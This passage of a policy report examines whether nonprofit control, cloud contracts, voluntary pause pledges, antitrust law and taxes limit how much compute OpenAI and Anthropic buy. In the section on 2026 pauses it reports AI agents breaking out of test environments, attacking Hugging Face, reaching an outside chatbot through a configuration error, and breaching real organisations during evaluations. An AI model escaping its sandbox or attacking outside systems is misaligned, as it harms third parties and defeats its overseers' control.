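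In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in charge, but announced that investors and employees would hold ordinary stock without a cap. Altman told employees in a letter that the cap had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work), but no longer did with many strong companies competing. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

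Altman's argument is reasonable, since if many companies share the market, none may earn enough to reach a high cap. But a cap that nobody reaches costs investors nothing, so while competition might make the cap unnecessary, it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to remove it. The need for capital explains that better. The cap would have mattered most if one company had pulled far ahead of the others, and removing it weakens the public's claim in that case.

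The recapitalisation, in which investors swapped their capped claims for shares, took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, ownership at closing looked like this:

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the former nonprofit) | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that would value the company at more than $5 trillion. The extra stake grows as the price rises further above the target, but OpenAI describes its size only as significant.

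Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total (the real figure is not public). In a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of payouts and everything after that. Its 26% of the shares pays more than this only if total payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares plus whatever the warrant adds.

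Defenders of the conversion can point out that the old claim might never have paid anything. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stresses that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its stake was worth more than the $97.4 billion Elon Musk offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, although OpenAI had grown in the meantime.

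Critics also doubt that the nonprofit controls the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Murray and Andhov likewise regard OpenAI as, in practice, a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The makeup of the boards gives the critics some support, since at first all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. However, the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, a power that OpenAI's original plan would have abolished. Keeping that power was a real gain for the critics in 2025, but the events of 2023 give good reason to doubt that the Foundation would use it against a determined management.

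### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Neither she nor California's attorney general used their position to keep the profit cap. They agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for commitments, mostly about safety and the nonprofit's control. None of the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) or the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) limits compute, chips or capital spending.

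The closest thing to a limit on compute spending is the Foundation's power to stop releases. Its Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A blocked release could cost OpenAI revenue and leave it with less money for compute. But while it waited, OpenAI could keep ordering chips and use them to run its existing models.

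California's memorandum also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company sells material assets as a whole, but not before it buys assets. OpenAI could therefore double its stock of chips without the Foundation's approval, though the Foundation could replace the directors who approved the purchase. Another clause entitles the Foundation to free use of OpenAI's models and research for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two sides disagree about how much use is reasonable. That could divert some compute to charitable work, but it wouldn't reduce the total.

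The commitments are at least hard to drop quietly. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics still considered the deal full of loopholes. The deal sets no limit on compute, so its enforcement terms hardly matter for compute spending.

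### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit lab into a commercial company. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. Restoring the old caps would not have limited reinvested profits, but the damages could have hurt OpenAI much more. If it had had to pay them all itself, it would have owed the equivalent of about 18% of its planned compute spending for 2026 to 2030.

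On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis that cites the court filings, explains that this was complicated because other claims in the case, including some under competition law, were still open. Musk therefore asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. When the analysis appeared, in August 2026 or later, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (26 November 2026) mentions his plan to appeal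 but no filing.

An appeal would probably focus on timing. Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and Murray and Andhov expect a higher court to consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. They also see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. A plaintiff may have little harm to show until after the deadline to sue has passed.

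### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a profit cap like OpenAI's. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trust holds special shares that let it elect a number of directors that rises in stages to a majority. It also receives advance notice of certain major decisions. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

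The powers Anthropic described for the trust do not include approving budgets or chip orders. The trust could restrain spending only by choosing directors willing to restrain it. Those directors would have some legal freedom to put the company's public purpose ahead of faster growth, but that purpose sets no maximum for compute. They would also have to act before the company signed its contracts, since Anthropic cannot cancel most of the compute deals it has already made.

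## Do contracts with cloud suppliers limit how much compute a lab can use?

Cloud contracts have restricted where OpenAI could get its compute, but no published term has capped how much it could use. Microsoft was once its only cloud supplier under the two companies' agreements. They loosened that restriction after OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft could provide. They later added a compute threshold, but it applied to Microsoft's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to very large minimum purchases from their suppliers, which make it expensive for either lab to slow down.

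### Exclusive supply from 2019

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its cloud service, Azure, became the only cloud on which OpenAI could operate, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft also became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's technology to businesses. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI said it planned to pay for compute by licensing some of its technology, since building a product would have meant changing its focus (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

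An exclusive supply contract can limit a lab's compute even if it sets no cap. Suppose a lab wants 10 gigawatts of capacity (data centre capacity is often measured by power draw) and its only permitted supplier can provide 7. The lab gets 7, even if it has the money for more and another supplier has 3 to spare.

Ámbito reports that relations became tense as OpenAI's needs outgrew Microsoft's capacity. Exclusivity therefore probably limited OpenAI's compute for a while, though neither company has published how much it went without. By 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal, meaning it could choose to supply new capacity before OpenAI turned to anyone else. Such a right doesn't let a supplier limit the lab's total compute, because the lab can go elsewhere when the supplier declines. In summer 2025 OpenAI agreed to run services on Google's cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend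 Their Agreement Again*). It was also planning Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank.

### When $100 billion of profit meant AGI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI included an unusual term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies could dispute for years whether a system met that definition.

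A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a financial test. Willison quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to that summary, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

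The $100 billion was a cumulative total, and the test was whether the systems *could* earn it. OpenAI might therefore have claimed AGI before earning the money, and Microsoft might have disagreed. The amount was close to Microsoft's own target of $92 billion from its OpenAI investments, set in planning documents from early 2023, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. The definition would probably have let Microsoft keep its rights until it could expect most of that return.

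The AGI clause did not restrict OpenAI's chip purchases before or after AGI. It affected how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's models, and so how much Microsoft stood to gain by building data centres for OpenAI.

### The compute threshold of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI recapitalised. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). The new agreement requires an independent panel of experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also extends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

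Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. The compute threshold was a condition on that freedom. It applied to models if all of the following were true:

- Microsoft was developing them.
- It was using OpenAI's intellectual property to try to build AGI.
- OpenAI had not yet declared AGI.

The thresholds did not apply to OpenAI's own models, or to any that Microsoft built without OpenAI's intellectual property. The announcement described them as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". It gave no number, and did not explain whether Microsoft was forbidden to train a model above the threshold or only needed OpenAI's permission.

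The threshold could still have limited Microsoft later. If the threshold was ten times the size of the leading systems of October 2025, and Microsoft began with a system as large as those and doubled its size every year, Microsoft would have reached the threshold after about three years and four months, in early 2029. But Microsoft could have avoided the threshold by developing its own methods before then, and a declaration of AGI would have ended the limit.

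OpenAI probably wanted the threshold to stop a richer partner from using OpenAI's technology to overtake it. That is a different aim from holding back whichever company has the most compute.

### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that neither changed the October terms. The definition of AGI and the process for declaring it stayed the same, so the compute threshold was presumably still in force.

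The statement described one remaining restriction on where OpenAI could use compute, which was that its "stateless" APIs had to run on Azure. An API is a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, and a stateless one handles each request without remembering earlier ones. Even stateless requests that came through OpenAI's partnership with Amazon had to run on Azure. If Azure had been full, OpenAI could have lost sales while it had spare chips in another company's data centre. But it could have made room on Azure by moving other work, such as training, to another cloud, since the agreement allowed it to commit to compute elsewhere.

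Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI could now serve all its products through any cloud, as OpenAI (2026) announced. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and new products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

The public record does not show whether the compute threshold survived this amendment. The announcement does not mention it, but the announcement only summarises the contract. Terms that an amendment leaves alone normally stay in force, which is some reason to think the threshold did too. But the threshold depended on a declaration of AGI, and the companies were removing AGI from other parts of their agreement. For example, OpenAI would now pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's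 technology progress". Willison and Foley both conclude from those words that the AGI clause is dead.

They are probably right about the revenue share, but the phrase covers nothing else. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the expert panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement mentions neither those rights nor the panel, so reaching AGI may still affect them.

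### What the revenue share takes

The share is reportedly 20%. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) notes that neither company has publicly confirmed this figure. According to the February statement, the share has always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the payment by selling through Amazon.

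A 20% share of $50 billion in revenue is $10 billion. If serving customers costs $30 billion, the payment takes half of the $20 billion left after that cost. The illustrative windfall clause would take nothing from a company of this size. OpenAI cannot reduce the payment by spending more on chips, as it could with a charge on taxable profit. Of the limits in this report so far, the revenue share takes the most money from a growing lab at an early stage.

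However, the April amendment put a cap on the total. Reuters (2026), citing The Information, reported that the cap was $38 billion, but could not verify the figure. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. If the cap counts only payments from 2026 onwards, and OpenAI's revenue grows as it forecast in July, that would probably happen in 2028. After that, OpenAI would pay nothing on additional revenue:

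| OpenAI's forecast, 2026–2030 | Without the cap | With a $38 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 billion | $840 billion |
| Paid to Microsoft | $168 billion | $38 billion |
| Average share of revenue | 20% | 4.5% |

The difference of $130 billion is about 15% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute over those years. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives a lower estimate of the saving, $97 billion. By either estimate, the cap gives OpenAI much more money for compute. With the cap, the revenue share also works in the opposite way to a windfall clause, because the rate drops to zero as the company becomes very large. In 2030 alone, an uncapped share of OpenAI's forecast revenue would be $70 billion, nearly twice the reported cap for the whole period.

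OpenAI had wanted this kind of relief for some time. Before the October deal, it reportedly told some investors that Microsoft's share would fall to around 8% by 2030. The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI* put the benefit at more than $50 billion, which OpenAI could spend on computing.

The amendment removed one reason for OpenAI to declare AGI early. Under the October terms, verified AGI would have ended the revenue share, saving OpenAI $10 billion a year if its annual revenue were $50 billion. The expert panel guarded against a declaration made for that reason. Under the April terms, reaching AGI no longer saves OpenAI any money, though reaching the cap does.

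Microsoft can spend its share on compute too. In the April announcement, Microsoft mentioned its work with OpenAI on gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. If Microsoft spent the $10 billion from the example on chips, the industry would have about as much compute as if OpenAI had bought them. Microsoft could then rent those chips to OpenAI. OpenAI would have to pay to use them, so the revenue share would still cost it money, but that share would have helped to build the capacity it needed.

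Microsoft appears to earn much more from selling compute to OpenAI than from the revenue share. In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, it received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox. Microsoft did not disclose how much came from the revenue share, but if OpenAI's revenue for the year is $36 billion, as it forecast in July, a 20% share would average $1.8 billion a quarter. Even if OpenAI's sales were double the forecast, most of the $10 billion would have come from cloud services. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, so it was using some of this compute before paying for it.

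### Contracts that require a lab to buy

OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services makes it harder for the company to slow down. The commitment equals about 29% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 to 2030, although its announcement gave no schedule and the purchases may extend beyond 2030. By early 2026, Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion. About 45% of that, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI, according to Foley. The April announcement did not mention the $250 billion commitment.

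Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, an average of about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less, it has to pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Amazon says the contract provides up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Anthropic's models.

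If Anthropic decided to slow down and used only $70 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $40 billion, so using less compute would save it nothing on this contract. Amazon could presumably rent the unused chips to somebody else.

Amazon has also agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in loans or other financing, in instalments of $5 billion. Each instalment depends on Anthropic reaching specified milestones for computing capacity. This is almost the reverse of a compute threshold, because Anthropic gets more money as its capacity grows.

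A minimum over ten years leaves some flexibility. Unless the contract has stricter yearly minimums, Anthropic could buy less for several months and make up the difference later. Suppliers can also be late, and Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. A short pause would therefore be much cheaper than a permanent cut in purchases.

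Besides its Amazon contract, Anthropic reported minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft in its amended filing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, or about one and a half times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue is lower than expected, these bills could leave no money to order more compute. The contracts would then limit Anthropic's growth, but only because it had already ordered more than it could afford.

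Anthropic's suppliers also take a cut of its sales when they sell access to Claude through their own clouds. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That increase alone was about 17% of Anthropic's revenue, close to OpenAI's reported rate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic can avoid the fee by selling to customers directly. But the cloud companies brought in nearly half of its revenue in those months, so it would risk losing sales if it stopped working with them.

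### Why the restrictions loosened

Most of the changes to the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement gave OpenAI more freedom or more money to expand:

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply OpenAI's compute | Azure only, then others if Microsoft declined | Any supplier | Any supplier |
| Who can host its APIs | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud |
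| Revenue share | Reportedly 20% | Same rate, until AGI | Same rate through 2030, with a total cap |
| Threshold on Microsoft's models | None announced | Well above 2025 systems | Not mentioned |

The two companies could make these changes because the contract required nobody else's consent, including that of people who hoped exclusivity would slow OpenAI down. OpenAI gained access to more suppliers, which it needed to grow. Microsoft gained a $250 billion purchase commitment from OpenAI and longer rights to its technology, and as a large shareholder it benefits when OpenAI grows. Suppliers are also poorly suited to enforcing limits on a customer's compute, because they lose sales when they do.

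A simpler explanation for the end of exclusivity is that both companies had ordinary commercial reasons to trade it away. Microsoft could not meet OpenAI's demand by itself, and it had reason to worry about depending on one customer for 45% of its cloud backlog. It was also working with Anthropic. Foley quotes analysts who describe a general shift towards using several suppliers and think the change could ease regulators' concerns about customer lock-in to Microsoft. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by April 2026, so the amendment partly approved what was already happening. The cap on the revenue share could also help OpenAI attract investors before a stock market listing.

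This explanation seems right, and it weakens any claim that the companies dismantled a safety measure. Microsoft used exclusivity to secure a return on its investment, and there is no sign that either company meant it to limit total compute. The history therefore can't show directly how a clause written to limit total compute would fare.

But such a clause would face the same commercial pressure. OpenAI's need for more compute made exclusivity burdensome, and a ceiling on compute would become burdensome once it began to limit what the lab could buy. The lab would want to buy more and the supplier would want to sell it. The ceiling would last only if someone outside the deal, who did not profit from the extra compute, could veto changes to it. California has such a veto over changes to OpenAI's commitments to the state. The published terms of the Microsoft agreement give no outsider a similar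 right over compute.

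## Do companies' own promises to slow down reach their hardware purchases?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to stop training or releasing models in certain circumstances, and both paused some work in 2026. Neither company is known to have cancelled or delayed a chip order or a data centre because of these promises, and OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030 grew by about 40% that year. An agreement among rivals to buy less compute would do more to limit purchases, but American courts might treat it as an illegal cartel.

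### What the companies promised

OpenAI's oldest promise, in its 2018 charter, is to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

This clause could never have restrained the leader, because it applied only if somebody else was ahead. OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether the other project deserved help. Lending chips as part of that help would have moved compute between companies without reducing the total. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026.

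Anthropic's pledge could have applied to a company in the lead. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which refers to pausing "training of more powerful models". Anthropic could have complied with that wording while ordering more chips to run the models it already had.

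Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead could still pause under that condition, which is the case that matters most here, but Anthropic would judge its own lead.

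The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Some may have been minor, but a company that can revise its promise every few weeks is not tightly bound by it.

### What stopped in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let projects resume one by one.

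By August OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), reaching that level meant pausing development to work on safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Forlini calls this OpenAI's first pause in development over safety. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

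The September pause began after a research model in training used a configuration error to get online and reach an outside chatbot. Anthropic had troubles of its own that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the pauses listed here:

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
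|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Varied by project |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

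The September dates come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August pause, details which computing jobs had stopped but doesn't mention chip orders or construction. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

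The pauses did serve their purpose. OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents try to break out of its training environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then patched the software and cut off internet access during training.

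### What they bought in the same months

OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, put the figure at $750 billion by late July. The presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, 43% above the February figure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of that gap may come from different definitions, because the February figure covered compute and the $856 billion figure covered compute and infrastructure.

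OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. Two days later it announced a data centre in Georgia that could cost more than $30 billion. It had already contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of power, for delivery between 2028 and 2032, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元*. In August, the month of the first training pause, Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

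One OpenAI project did run into difficulty that month. While OpenAI was negotiating a lease on a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, Nvidia cut its proposed financial guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The reason was financial and unrelated to safety. Insider.gr's *Nvidia*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says investors were worried about Nvidia's exposure.

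Anthropic kept buying too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September that called on the industry to slow down. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic began signing contracts to buy and lease chips in partners' data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. These contracts may be consistent with the essay, since Amodei wanted companies to spend more time testing and aligning their models, which they can do while their compute grows. But they show that a commitment to slower development can have little effect on purchases.

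The chip market has weakened since then, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus at the end of November. There is no evidence that the pauses caused it, and an 11-day stop that ended on 1 October would be an unlikely cause. Altman had warned that month that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders, which seems a more plausible explanation.

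### Why a stopped training run leaves purchases alone

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for one large training run. If it stops the run for two weeks, it frees 420,000 chip-days, just over 1% of its compute for the year. The lab has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so it will look for other work for them. It could use them to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test the model that prompted the pause. Some might sit idle for a while, because moving work between secure clusters takes time.

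During the August pause, OpenAI increased the compute it devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its tests in September also used a vast amount of computing power.

The safeguards that let a company end a pause can increase its need for chips. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If 50,000 of the lab's chips do work that needs monitoring, the lab needs another 10,000 to keep doing the same amount of work. Over a year, that comes to 3.65 million chip-days, nearly nine times what the two-week pause freed.

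Anthropic's long-term contracts make a short pause even less likely to affect its orders. The main exception is its deal with SpaceX, which it can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). No completed training pause is known to have lasted 90 days.

A long pause could reduce hardware purchases. A lab that expected to train nothing large for two years would need fewer new chips, and delays to its models might reduce its sales and frighten its investors. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this. In December OpenAI expected revenue of nearly $105 billion the following year, about three times its earlier forecast for 2026, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

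A company could also promise to place no new orders while a pause lasted. This would be slow to affect its computing capacity, since power for the Georgia site will not start to arrive until 2028. Someone worried about a model escaping from its test environment this week has good reason to stop the training run first.

### Calls to slow down together

Labs often say that they cannot slow down alone, so the more interesting proposals are for joint restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries. Three public initiatives of 2026 point the same way:

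- *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, appears to be the letter that Forlini describes as a call for coordinated pacing between countries. Forlini mentions no limit on compute in it.
- Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* stresses that he wants a slower pace of capability development, not a moratorium. The limits in these accounts are on pace, and the companies would have to decide whether that included compute.
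- The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported terms on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a limit on compute.

A limit on pace could cap compute, but it could just as well set a minimum gap between model generations. Under a six-month gap, a lab could double its chips while it waited and then train a bigger model.

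### When restraint becomes a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An agreement to buy less compute could also look like a buyers' cartel. Suppose three labs would each have bought 100,000 chips but agree to buy 80,000 each. They can serve fewer customers, so the price of AI services probably rises. Chipmakers lose 60,000 sales or cut their prices to find other buyers. Customers and chipmakers could both sue, and American law lets private plaintiffs claim three times their losses.

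A lab that decided by itself to buy 80,000 chips would not breach this ban, because it would have made no agreement. Different rules apply to the conduct of a single dominant company.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI labs that together cut their hardware purchases on the grounds that the race was unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

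The European Union has punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI labs that agreed to slow down would have a better motive, but the case shows that companies can form an illegal cartel without fixing prices.

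Limits are more likely to be legal if a legitimate joint project needs them. Two labs that test a model together might be able to agree not to release it until the test ends. But they would find it much harder to show that the test required each lab to cap its total stock of chips.

What could the government do to make such a cap safe? The labs have a few options:

| Form of permission | What it would do | Why it might not be enough |
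|---|---|---|
| Review by the Justice Department | Tell the companies whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | Private plaintiffs and states could still sue |
| General guidance from the agencies | Explain which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable | It would not change the statute |
| The existing law on joint research | Reduce some of the legal risk | Holland & Knight call the protection partial, and buying fewer chips is not research |
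| A new exemption from Congress | Remove liability for the conduct it covers | It would have to cover limits on compute, and probably state law too |

The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "moat-digging" and suspects that the leading labs want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

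Kanter's point is persuasive for sharing test results or warnings about attacks. In 2014, the agencies similarly said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle what companies may agree about output or the pace of development. The legality of a joint limit on chip purchases is therefore uncertain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in November whether coordinated slowing needed special protection.

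Ferguson's suspicion has some force for compute. If every lab agreed not to increase its number of chips, the leader would keep its lead and a smaller rival could never buy enough chips to catch up. The labs could let smaller companies keep growing, but then competitors would be deciding among themselves who could expand, which is hardly better under antitrust law. If the government set the limits, the labs would not need an agreement with one another, but the limits would be compulsory.

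## Can taxes discourage reinvestment in compute?

An ordinary tax on profits barely discourages an American company from buying chips, because it can immediately deduct their full cost from its taxable profit. A tax on hardware would discourage purchases more, but the rates lawmakers proposed in 2026 are mostly low. The proposals mainly aimed to help workers who lose jobs to AI and to spread its gains more widely. None of the 2026 bills described here appears to have become law.

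### What a profits tax does to a chip purchase

AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* traces the current rule to a law of 4 July 2025, which gave data-centre equipment "100 percent bonus depreciation", the American name for full expensing. The federal tax rate on corporate profit is 21%. Suppose a company earns $10 billion, before any deduction for chips, and spends all of it on chips that last five years:

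| First year ($ billion) | With expensing | Without expensing |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before chips | 10 | 10 |
| Deduction for chips | 10 | 2 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 8 |
| Tax at 21% | 0 | 1.68 |

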